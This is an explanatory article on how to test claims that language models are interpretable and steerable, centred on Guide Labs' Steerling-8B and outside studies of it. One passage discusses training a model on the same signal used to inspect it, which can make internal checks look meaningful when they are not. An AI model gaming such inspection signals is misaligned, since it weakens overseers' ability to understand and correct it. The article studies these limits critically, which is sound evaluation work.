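# Independent evaluation of claims that language models are interpretable and steerable

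## What it means to call a language model interpretable or steerable

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible piece of text is to come next. Developers call it interpretable if people can use the numbers inside it to find out why it produced a given output, and steerable if people can change the output by editing those numbers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes both claims about Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs.

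Developers use "interpretable" and "steerable" to describe a wide range of results. One developer may have shown only that a classifier can detect the topic "tenancy law" in the model's internal numbers. Another may have shown that amplifying that topic inside the model makes it write fluently about tenancy law in response to nearly any prompt.

### From text to scores

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then rewrites these lists, and each layer mixes in information from other tokens. The list at one token position in one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B-Chat, a Meta model often used in steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). After the last layer, the model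 combines the hidden state with a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

As a simplified example, suppose the input is "Please send the keys to the", the last hidden state is h = (2, 1), and the vocabulary contains only two words: "buyer", with weights (1, 0.5), and "tenant", with weights (0.5, 1).

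- Logit for "buyer": 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5
- Logit for "tenant": 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.0

Softmax gives "buyer" 62% and "tenant" 38%.

Nobody decided what the 2 and the 1 should mean. Training adjusted the weights until the model predicted well, and people have to work out afterwards what the intermediate numbers mean. They usually do so in terms of concepts. A concept is a topic, style or property with a human-readable name that someone claims the model represents. Madsen and colleagues define it as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for the human reader. This distinction is useful because the description can be wrong even when the variable is real.

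### Ways to change what a model writes

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they alter. Prompting alters the input, for example by adding "mention tenancy law". Finetuning alters the weights through further training, which is expensive and hard to undo. Steering edits hidden states or concept activations while the model runs. It leaves the input and weights unchanged, so turning the edit off restores the original model.

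The simplest edit adds a steering vector, a direction v that pushes the output towards a concept (or away from it, with a minus sign):

h becomes h + strength × v

The steering strength is just a number that somebody has to choose. The vector needs more work. A common recipe is the difference of means: collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, record a hidden state for each, and subtract one average from the other. With three pairs of texts and two numbers per hidden state:

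| Pair | Text about tenancy law | Text about other contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (3, 2) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Mean | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

So v = (1, 3). Adding it at strength 1 to the hidden state from the example about the keys gives (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4). The logits become 5.0 for "buyer" and 5.5 for "tenant", and the probabilities swap: "tenant" now has 62%. At strength 0.5 the two words tie. At strength −1 "tenant" drops to 18%. (Real experiments usually add the vector at a middle layer, and the layers above it then transform the result in ways nobody can work out by hand.)

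An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Braun used 250 pairs per vector. In one pair, both prompts asked whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, but one ended with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The vector for short-sightedness was the average difference between the hidden states at those letters in layer 13. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of pairs, the layer and the token position as choices that differ between such recipes, and a developer can tune each of them.

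The average also doesn't show how much the differences vary in direction. For example, (5, 1), (−4, 5) and (2, 3) point in quite different directions but have the same mean, (1, 3), as the differences in the table. Braun found, over 36 sets of questions, that vectors steer more reliably when the differences used to compute them point in similar directions. The recipe assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, which seems to be roughly true for some concepts but not for others.

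A second way to find a steerable concept is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a fixed direction multiplied by an activation, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers, or another language model, name the features after looking at the texts on which they are active. Researchers steer the model by raising a feature's activation or setting it to zero. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real hidden states, where 1 would mean the same direction. Training the SAE again from a different random start can also produce different features, which Madsen and colleagues give as a reason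 not to rely on them.

Both methods work on a model that somebody has already trained. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, is a layer that developers build in during training. It expresses the hidden state through named concepts before the model computes its output. Each concept has a direction and an activation, and whatever the concepts do not account for goes into a remainder (the papers call it the residual). The hidden state (2, 1) might break down like this:

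| Part | Activation × direction | Contribution to h | Contribution to the "tenant" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 0.5 × (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.75 |
| Sales | 0.5 × (2, −2) | (1, −1) | −0.5 |
| Remainder | | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

Setting the activation of "tenancy law" to 1 has the same effect here as adding the steering vector at strength 0.5. Setting it to 0 lowers the score for "tenant" by 1.75.

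The table also serves as an explanation of the output. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, and sounding plausible is not enough. The sums in a concept bottleneck are exact, which is a real advantage, but they don't guarantee that the labels are accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an activation labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sums also don't show why the layers below set "tenancy law" to 0.5.

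### Four claims that people run together

"The model represents tenancy law" can mean at least four things: that a property can be read from the model, that the model uses it, that changing it changes the output as intended, and that this works reliably across concepts, prompts and settings. In a pilot study reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, typically because a verb such as "encodes" suggested cause and effect where the experiment had found a correlation. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad findings.

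To read a property from a language model, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the property in hidden states. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on texts it was not trained on, together with a check that it does not rely on a shortcut. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, describes such a check for a probe meant to predict the height of whatever object the instruction names. If the instruction changes from the red mug to the blue bowl and the probe still tracks the mug's height, it was not detecting the intended property.

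A probe can pass all such checks even if the model doesn't use the property it detects. To show that the model uses the property, evaluators need to remove it and see whether the output changes. They also need to repeat the intervention with a random or unrelated concept or direction, to see how any disturbance of that size would affect the output.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether a model uses the features that a truth probe reads. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and took an existing probe that reads truth from its hidden states. They then ranked the SAE features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features for the probe were also in the top 100 for the model. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and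 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On statements kept out of the ranking, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order was the same, but the gap between the shared features and the probe-only features was much smaller. This is a small study of one model and one task, but this kind of test is needed to support a claim that a model uses what a probe reads.

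The same experiment shows that finding features a model uses is not enough to control its answers. In a run on 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The answers became no more accurate, so the deletion would not have helped someone who wanted honest answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result with medical questions, where steering along a fixed direction failed to correct errors although the relevant information was readable.

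To show control, a tester has to steer the model and measure whether the output moves towards the intended concept more than it does with a random direction, while the text stays coherent. The example about the keys shows why the comparison is needed. The direction (−3, 1) is as long as v and at right angles to it, so it has nothing to do with tenancy law as the table defines it, yet adding it raises "tenant" to 82%, more than adding v does. With 4,096 numbers instead of two, an unrelated direction is less likely to have this effect, but a large push in any direction still disturbs the layers above, so the tester has to measure how much.

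Being able to steer a model with a representation does not prove that the model normally uses that representation, either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a vector which reliably makes a model more polite gives control over its behaviour. But the vector may mix several concepts, or work through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

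A steering vector's average effect is the wrong measure of its reliability. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but their effects varied widely from one test question to the next and were often the opposite of what was intended.

Results can depend just as heavily on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) score steered text from 0 to 4 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency, and combined the three into one score. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, difference-of-means vectors scored 2.76 for broad targets such as "be enthusiastic" but 0.07 for exact ones such as using the word "hooray". Plain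 prompting scored around 3 regardless of how specific the target was. A developer who tested only broad targets could truthfully report that the method works, but would miss its failure on exact ones.

To show that a steering method is reliable, evaluators need to test it on many concepts and many prompts and count the failures. They also need to choose the steering strength and other settings by a rule that does not depend on the results being scored.

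### Who runs the test

The developer's own staff can run all these tests and are usually the first to do so. The developer can also hire a contractor, whose task and report it controls. An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests the developer's claim, is not part of the developer, and does not need its approval to publish. Auditors call these first-, second- and third-party testing.

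A contractor is not an outside evaluator just because its own name is on the report, and an unpaid evaluator invited by the company may not be one either. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the company sets the terms whether it invites evaluators or pays them. They write that the companies that build the leading models largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

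Whether outsiders can interpret or steer a model depends partly on their access to it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Nobody can fit a probe or add a steering vector through a chat window. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can inspect and edit the hidden states without the developer's permission.

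Who runs the test matters more for claims about steering than for a maths exam with an answer key. The developer chooses the concepts, the steering strength, the judge model and the examples in the announcement, and can stop when the result looks good. Suppose a steering vector has no effect, and each trial has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. After 20 independent trials, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%, and readers who see only that trial can't tell that it was luck.

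Researchers can cherry-pick results without bad faith, because trying several steering strengths is a normal part of the work. Xu and colleagues also tried several, but they picked the strength on one set of questions and scored the method on another. Outside evaluators can cherry-pick too, in favour of failures, so they ought to fix the concepts, the rule for choosing the strength and the judge model before looking at any steered text.

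## Breaking a developer's claims into testable statements: Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B on 23 February 2026. In its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claimed that the model could trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to its training data, and that users could amplify or suppress concepts without retraining. These claims are too vague to test as written. "Trace" could mean finding the cause of an output or finding something that resembles it. "Amplify" does not specify by how much, for which concepts or compared with what.

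An evaluator therefore starts by rewriting each claim as a statement that a specific result would refute. Guide Labs has made this fairly easy. It published the model's weights, and in the August 2026 technical report, Madsen and colleagues described the architecture, the training and several things that went wrong. Some claims became narrower between the launch and the report, so the evaluator has to decide which version to test.

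### How the concept module works

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 blank ("masked") positions over many steps, in any order, instead of adding tokens one at a time at the end of the text. Each position still has a hidden state in each layer, and the model computes logits from the hidden state in the last layer.

Guide Labs put a concept bottleneck, which it calls the concept module, between the last layer and the logits. The module has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones, which the developers call "known" and "unknown". Guide Labs made most of the labels by having another language model tag 44 million short passages, sorting the tags into clusters, and having the same model name each cluster. A smaller model then used the labels to annotate the training text. The unlabelled concepts have no annotations, and training pushed them to capture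 whatever the labelled ones miss.

For each hidden state h, the module does the following:

1. Two small networks compute an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept.
2. The module multiplies each activation by the concept's direction and adds up the results. The labelled concepts give one sum, k, and the unlabelled ones another, u.
3. The remainder is whatever is left: r = h − k − u.
4. The output layer receives k + u + r.

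Because a logit is a weighted sum, it splits the same way:

logit = contribution of k + contribution of u + contribution of r

These are equations 5 to 8 in the technical report. In the keys example, the hidden state (2, 1) gave "tenant" a logit of 1.75 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.0. From here on, suppose that "tenancy law" is a labelled concept and "sales" is an unlabelled one.

### What the exact sum guarantees

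Steps 3 and 4 cancel out. The module subtracts k and u from h and then adds them back, so the output layer always receives h itself, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. The contributions therefore add up to the correct logit whatever concepts are used. Suppose we replace the two concepts with one called "volcanoes", and arbitrarily give it the direction (1, −1) and the activation 0.7. It contributes −0.35 to the logit for "tenant". The remainder is now (1.3, 1.7) and contributes 2.35, so the total is still 2.0.

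The same equations show that, without edits, the output is the same as it would be without the module. Only training ties the concepts to the output. During training, Guide Labs often replaced k with a version computed from the correct labels. It also randomly dropped parts of the remainder (10% in the main training run and 30% in a later one) so that the model would do badly if it relied on the remainder. Experiments are needed to test whether this worked.

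The equation gives the exact effect of editing a concept on each logit, but only for one position at one step and only if the other parts stay fixed. Once the model fills in a different word, the hidden states at other positions also change, in ways that can't be predicted from the equation. The equation also doesn't show whether a concept's label is right or explain why the layers below activated the concept. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this last limit, writing that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

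In *simulus shortform*, simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that Guide Labs trained the activations to match concept labels, which could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The user called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The objection does weaken one kind of evidence, because if training rewards activations for matching the labels, a good match shows little about how the model reaches its decisions. But an evaluator can still test whether the concepts have a causal effect by editing the activations and watching the output.

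Guide Labs argues that building interpretability into a model is better than trying to interpret it after training. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomized the last layer of an image classifier and then applied fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture. The methods still produced plausible highlights, although part of the model no longer worked. Madsen and colleagues also cite a finding that sparse autoencoders with random features do as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. With a concept module, the list of concepts is fixed before training, and each direction is a parameter of the model, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. The overhead seems modest. The module accounts for about 4% of the parameters at this size, and *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail,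 Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes interpretability as a "fixed tax" that doesn't grow with the model.

This is a decent argument for trying the design, but Steerling-8B still needs to undergo the tests that the other methods failed. The exact sum fails Adebayo's test because it would be just as exact with random directions.

### How much of the output the concepts carry

In December 2025 Ismail and colleagues described a module with no remainder, in which "every prediction must go through concepts". The released model has a remainder, and Madsen and colleagues explain why in the technical report. They trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one with a remainder and one without. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, the model with a remainder levelled off at 0.36 and the one without at about 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so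 the model without a remainder lost nearly half of the margin over guessing. Its loss on held-out text was also much higher throughout.

At launch, however, Guide Labs reported that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the launch test removed the remainder from a finished 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the experiment in the report trained a smaller model without one. Together, they leave the claim that most of each prediction goes through the concepts, which is weaker than the December claim.

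Guide Labs measures "most" with a figure called concept contribution. It takes the size of each part's contribution to a logit, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divides the labelled and unlabelled parts by the total:

(|k part| + |u part|) / (|k part| + |u part| + |r part|)

For "tenant" this gives (1.75 + 0.5) / (1.75 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 75%. The developer's figures for Steerling-8B, averaged over many predictions, appear below with two other measures. Mid-training was a second run on 150 billion tokens, after the main run on 1.2 trillion.

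| Measure | After main training | After mid-training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment (1 to 5, higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of labelled and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The main problem with concept contribution is that it counts the 101,196 unlabelled concepts as explained. In the example, "tenancy law" alone contributes 1.75 / 3 = 58%, and the other 17 percentage points come from a concept without a label. Guide Labs trained the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave over, so they are effectively a second remainder until somebody finds out what they mean. A model could score 0.876 even if its labelled concepts contributed almost nothing. The evaluator should ask for the share of the 33,732 labelled concepts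 alone, or compute it from the released weights.

Some of the unlabelled concepts seem to mean something. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looked at the tokens each one promotes most and found concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode. On the company's own coherence measure, scores centred on 0.20 to 0.30 for the unlabelled concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. The unlabelled concepts might count as explanations once somebody has named them and checked the names, but they shouldn't count before that.

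Ignoring the signs can also hide how much a logit depends on the remainder. If the labelled part adds 10 to a logit, the unlabelled part subtracts 9 and the remainder adds 1, concept contribution is 95%. But the logit is only 2, and half of it comes from the remainder. The evaluator can check for this by setting the remainder to zero and measuring how many predictions change.

The bottom row of the table matters for suppression. If the labelled and unlabelled parts carry the same information, somebody can switch off "tenancy law" and leave a copy of it in the unlabelled part. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, while concept contribution was climbing, so a higher contribution doesn't imply a cleaner separation. The overlap is also worst in the chat version, which is the one behind Clarity, the chat product that Guide Labs launched in June 2026. An evaluator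 has to name the version under test. (The launch figure for concept contribution was "over 84%", which doesn't quite match either of the first two columns, so it's worth asking which version and which texts it came from.)

### Whether the labels are right

Guide Labs offers three pieces of evidence for its labels, and each of them tests something different.

At launch, Steerling-8B's developer reported that the model detects labelled concepts in text with an AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than a passage without it, so guessing would give 50%. Because most concepts are rare, a detector with an AUC of about 96% may still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. For example, it might catch 80% of the passages about tenancy law and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If 1 passage in 1,000 is about tenancy law, then out of 100,000 passages it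 flags 80 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly.

The answers counted as correct in such a test also come from Guide Labs' automatic annotator. Madsen and colleagues had a judge model rate how strongly the annotator's concepts were present in new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, roughly "moderately present". A high AUC shows only agreement with the annotator, whose labels may be wrong.

Label alignment tests whether the tokens a concept promotes fit its label. For a sample of concepts, Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most, and a judge model rated their fit from 1 to 5. The averages of 3.73 and 3.77 lie between "partially represent" and "mostly represent". They don't show how many concepts scored 1 or 2, so the evaluator should ask for that number. A concept can also promote the right words and still be active in the wrong texts, so the same concepts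 need to score well on both this measure and the AUC.

The third piece is a study with people. Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and listed the words that were unusually common in passages with each label. Nine annotators, who didn't see the labels, tried to name what the words had in common. They judged 55% of the responses to describe a recognizable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be noise. In a second phase, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

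| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' label | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

This careful study shows that the machine-written labels are good names for groups of passages. But the annotators never saw anything from inside Steerling-8B. The word lists came from the annotated text, so the results would have been the same even if the model had learned to use the concept labelled "tenancy law" for something else. To test the model's concepts, the evaluator would show people passages that strongly activate a concept and ask them to pick its label from a list that includes close alternatives.

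One model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tagged the passages, named the clusters, and graded both label alignment and steering, so any blind spot it has could affect all four steps. People who rated a small sample of tags and concepts scored them about 0.4 points higher than the model did, so there's no sign that it inflated those scores. An outside evaluator would still want a different judge.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

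Guide Labs uses integrated gradients to show which parts of the prompt mattered. The method moves a prompt token in small steps from the mask (which the model learned to treat as missing information) to the actual token, uses the slope to estimate each step's effect on a logit, and adds up the estimates. Madsen and colleagues define a token's effect more directly, as the change in the logit when the mask replaces the token. An evaluator can therefore mask the tokens one by one and compare the real changes with the estimates. The claim fails if masking the top-ranked tokens changes the logit no more than masking random ones.

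Of Guide Labs' claims, the one about training data changed most between the launch and the technical report. At launch, the company wrote of the training data that "drove the output". In March, it wrote in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) that it could trace harmful text to the documents that "shaped" it. In June, Madsen and colleagues released an early version of the technical report, which refers to training data that the output "resembles". In the later version, under the heading "Similarity not causation", they say that they do not claim training influence.

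The method fits the later wording. The system averages the hidden states over a piece of output, and a small network translates the average into the format of a separate embedding model, which represents similar texts as similar lists of numbers. The system then searches about 11 billion passages of training text for the nearest matches. In one of the March examples, the model had started a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the matches included a passage on disproof by counterexample. That passage is on a related topic, but nothing suggests that the model learned the proof from it.

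The index holds only training text, so the search returns training text for any query, even a newly written paragraph. An evaluator could add documents that the model never saw to the index. If these documents rank as high as the training documents, the search finds similar texts and can't identify sources. To show that a document drove an output, Guide Labs would have to estimate how the model would behave without it, for instance by retraining a smaller model without that document. Madsen and colleagues rule out the usual estimates because they would take too much computation at this scale. They report that the search found the right passage among its top ten results for 96.8% of 1,000 queries, but each query was itself a passage from the index, so this only shows that compressing the index did little harm.

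### What the steering scores show

To amplify a concept, Guide Labs scales its direction to length 1, multiplies it by the steering strength and adds it to the hidden states at all masked positions, in every layer from a chosen one upwards. Guide Labs sets each concept's strength so that the largest direct effect on any logit equals a fixed target. In the two-word example, the direction (1, 3) becomes (0.32, 0.95), which raises the logit for "tenant" by 1.11 and the logit for "buyer" by 0.79. For a target of 2, the strength would be 2 / 1.11 = 1.8. An evaluator can therefore fix one target in advance instead of 33,732 separate strengths.

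The addition happens before the concept module, and the module passes the hidden state on unchanged. So this is an ordinary steering vector whose direction comes from training instead of from pairs of texts. That direction may well be better, but, as with other steering vectors, successful steering wouldn't show that the model normally uses the concept. The similarity also makes it hard to defend Madsen and colleagues' claim in the technical report that steering without prompts "is not possible in other existing models". They go on to cite several papers that do it.

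Guide Labs has published two sets of scores. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, February 2026) demonstrated the method by adding the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" to the neutral prompt "Things to do before you start", and then tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. For the technical report, Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts on one fixed prompt. Both times, a judge model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

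| Test | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, no steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| February, steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Report, before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Report, before mid-training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Report, before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Report, after mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

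The scores in the report run from 0 to 2. Nguyen's almost certainly use the same scale, since some are well above 1 and the judge was again a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but an evaluator should confirm this with Guide Labs.

Between February and August, the concept score for steered text rose from 0.783 to 1.247 and the quality score fell from 1.371 to 1.064. A higher steering strength would produce both changes. A different checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) seems less likely to be the cause, because both models had trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and may well be the same one. But steering strength can't explain the difference in quality for unsteered text, which scored 1.633 in February and 1.108 in the report, although the report's figure is for the checkpoint before mid-training. The prompts probably matter as well, because quality rose from 1.108 to 1.588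 when Madsen and colleagues put the concept's label and description in front of their fixed prompt. The published figures don't separate these causes, but running the released weights with both sets of prompts at several strengths would separate them.

The comparison with prompting is less favorable to Guide Labs. Before mid-training, naming the concept in the prompt gave a combined score of 1.156, against 1.020 for steering. Mid-training raised the steering score to 1.148, still slightly below what prompting achieved on the earlier, weaker checkpoint. Madsen and colleagues didn't report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, and the evaluator should add one. When Guide Labs launched Clarity, it conceded that modifying the prompt can often achieve the same result as amplification.

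Before mid-training, steering also failed completely for about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, whose activations stayed near zero at every steering strength. The model therefore fell far short of Nguyen's claim that users can inject any concept it has learned. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the absence of injected concepts during training, so they added four short phases with injected concepts to mid-training. These phases rewarded the model for a high activation of the injected concept and for giving high probability to words that are unusually common in passages with that concept's label.

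In trial runs on 10 billion tokens, adding the phases to ordinary mid-training raised the concept score only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. Most of the gain in concept expression therefore came from further training in general, at least in this one comparison.

Because training rewarded high concept activation after steering, a high activation is weak evidence that steering worked. A model that has learned to favour a concept's typical words may also earn a good concept score just by using words like "landlord" and "lease" often. The judge is instructed to go by meaning, but the evaluator should check its scores against people's. Knowing which concepts appeared in the steering data would also help, because the evaluator could then score the others separately.

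Suppressing a concept may be more useful than promoting one, since a prompt is a poor way to stop a model from mentioning something. To suppress a concept, Guide Labs combines a negative steering vector with a direct reduction in the logits of all words that the concept promotes. Reducing the logits works rather like a list of discouraged words. A model could avoid "landlord" and "lease" and still discuss the same dispute in other terms, so the test should include a plain word filter for comparison.

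The strongest published figure for suppression comes from Guide Labs' March article. On harmful requests from the WildGuard dataset, concept control cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs wrote that this beat finetuning on 10,000 examples, but the finetuned model was a LLaMA model, not Steerling-8B, so the comparison changes both the method and the model. Part of the method overwrites the model's activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that", so refusals are to be expected. The evaluator needs to apply the same edit to harmless requests and count how many the model still answers.

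### The claims in testable form

Each statement below still needs a numerical threshold. If the claim is that removing the remainder does little harm, the evaluator has to decide how many points of lost accuracy would contradict it, and should do so before running the test. Ideally, Guide Labs would agree to the threshold in advance, so that the company can't dispute it afterwards.

| Statement to test | Guide Labs' evidence | What would refute it |
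|---|---|---|
| The parts of each logit add up exactly | The equations | A mismatch larger than rounding error (unlikely, and passing shows little) |
| Labelled concepts carry most of each prediction | Concept contribution of 0.876, with unlabelled concepts included | A labelled share below half, or a large loss of accuracy without the other parts |
| The labels describe what the model's concepts respond to | AUC of 96.2%; alignment of 3.77 out of 5; a study of labels for text | People can't match a concept's most active passages to its label |
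| The highlighted prompt tokens influenced the output | The method itself | Masking them changes the logit no more than masking random tokens |
| The retrieved training passages drove the output | None; the report claims only similarity | Passages the model never saw rank as high |
| Users can amplify any labelled concept | Concept 1.247 and quality 1.064, each out of 2 | Many concepts do no better than a random direction of the same size |
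| Steering does something that prompting can't | Before mid-training, prompting scored higher | A plain prompt matches steering on both scores |
| Suppression removes a topic and leaves the rest alone | Harmful answers down from 80% to 29% | The topic returns in other words, a word filter does as well, or the model refuses harmless requests |

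## What outside tests of Steerling-8B found

Two research groups have published experiments relevant to Guide Labs' claims, and their results seem to conflict. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Steerling-8B's medical mistakes by editing its concepts, but did no better than when they edited random concepts. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, found that Steerling-8B's predictions follow its labelled concepts, and that steering strongly changes word choice in a miniature model of the same design. Both papers have gaps, some large enough to change the conclusion.

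### Correcting mistakes on patient cases

Basu and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Waymark, released their study in March 2026, a few weeks after the model came out. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short patient cases and asked it whether each contained a hazard that required action. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged the cases independently, settled disagreements by consensus, and found 144 hazards, 132 of them in the physician-written half.

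The model answered in free text. A simple program (a parser) then searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care" and counted a detection if it found one.

Without steering, Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). It also flagged 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so a flag was very weak evidence of a real hazard.

For each case, the researchers then chose 20 "hazard concepts" to edit, based on the concepts' activations rather than their names. They compared each concept's average activation in hazards the model had caught with its average in hazards the model had missed, leaving out the case at hand, and took the concepts with the largest differences. They fixed the activations of these concepts at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 throughout the answer. As a control, they fixed random concepts at 0 and 1. They also tried values that the model had produced on caught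 hazards.

In the physician-written half, the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47 before any editing:

| Edit | Misses corrected (of 85) | Detections spoiled (of 47) | Hazards caught afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from caught hazards | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

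Setting the hazard concepts to 0, which switches them off, worked best of the five fixed values. This is odd, because if these concepts helped the model notice hazards, switching them off should have caused more misses and corrected none.

### Why the random control decides the reading

Steering corrected 17 of the model's misses, or 20%, but spoiled 25 correct detections. Switching off 20 random concepts corrected 26 misses, so the 17 corrections are no evidence that the concepts chosen for steering had anything to do with hazards. Nor do they support the more hopeful reading that those concepts influence the decision and only need finer adjustment.

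Basu and colleagues report p = 0.84 for the difference between hazard and random concepts. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two conditions disagree. On the counts in the table, this test gives a p-value between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on how much the two sets of caught hazards overlap. The 0.84 therefore probably comes from another comparison, perhaps one that includes the harmless cases. None of these values is close to significance. A test on 132 cases could still miss an advantage of a few percentage points for hazard concepts, but the random concepts did slightly better.

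It is unclear why so many answers flipped. The paper's explanation is that any disturbance throws the model off, but switching off random concepts hardly disturbs it. Across the 400 cases, 99.92% of concept activations were already below 0.01. The average was about 0.0001, compared with 0.05 for the chosen hazard concepts. The module also uses only the most active concepts, according to the page for *Steerling*, Guide Labs' software package for running the model, so switching off an inactive one may change nothing. Yet switching off random concepts flipped 55 answers, more than the 42 flipped by the larger edit to the hazard concepts.

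Chance is a simpler explanation for the results in the table, which are roughly what a second run without steering would produce. Basu and colleagues generated the unsteered answers at a temperature of 1.0, so the program drew words at random according to the model's probabilities. If the unedited model answered the 132 cases again, with the same 36% chance of an alarm in each, it would "correct" about 30 of the 85 misses and "spoil" about 30 of the 47 detections. If the chance instead varies between the 18 clinical categories, as it surely does, it would correct about 21 misses and spoil about 21 detections. (This second estimate uses the paper's counts by category, which add up to 51 detections in this half instead of 47.)

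The paper reports no second run without steering, which would have been the easiest way to measure how much the results vary by chance. The researchers did fix the random seed, but changing a single word can still change the rest of an answer. Another experiment gives an idea of the variation. When the researchers added a racial or ethnic description to the physician-written cases, the model caught 49 hazards for Hispanic patients, 59 for white patients and 64 for Black patients. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, so differences this large may well be due to chance.

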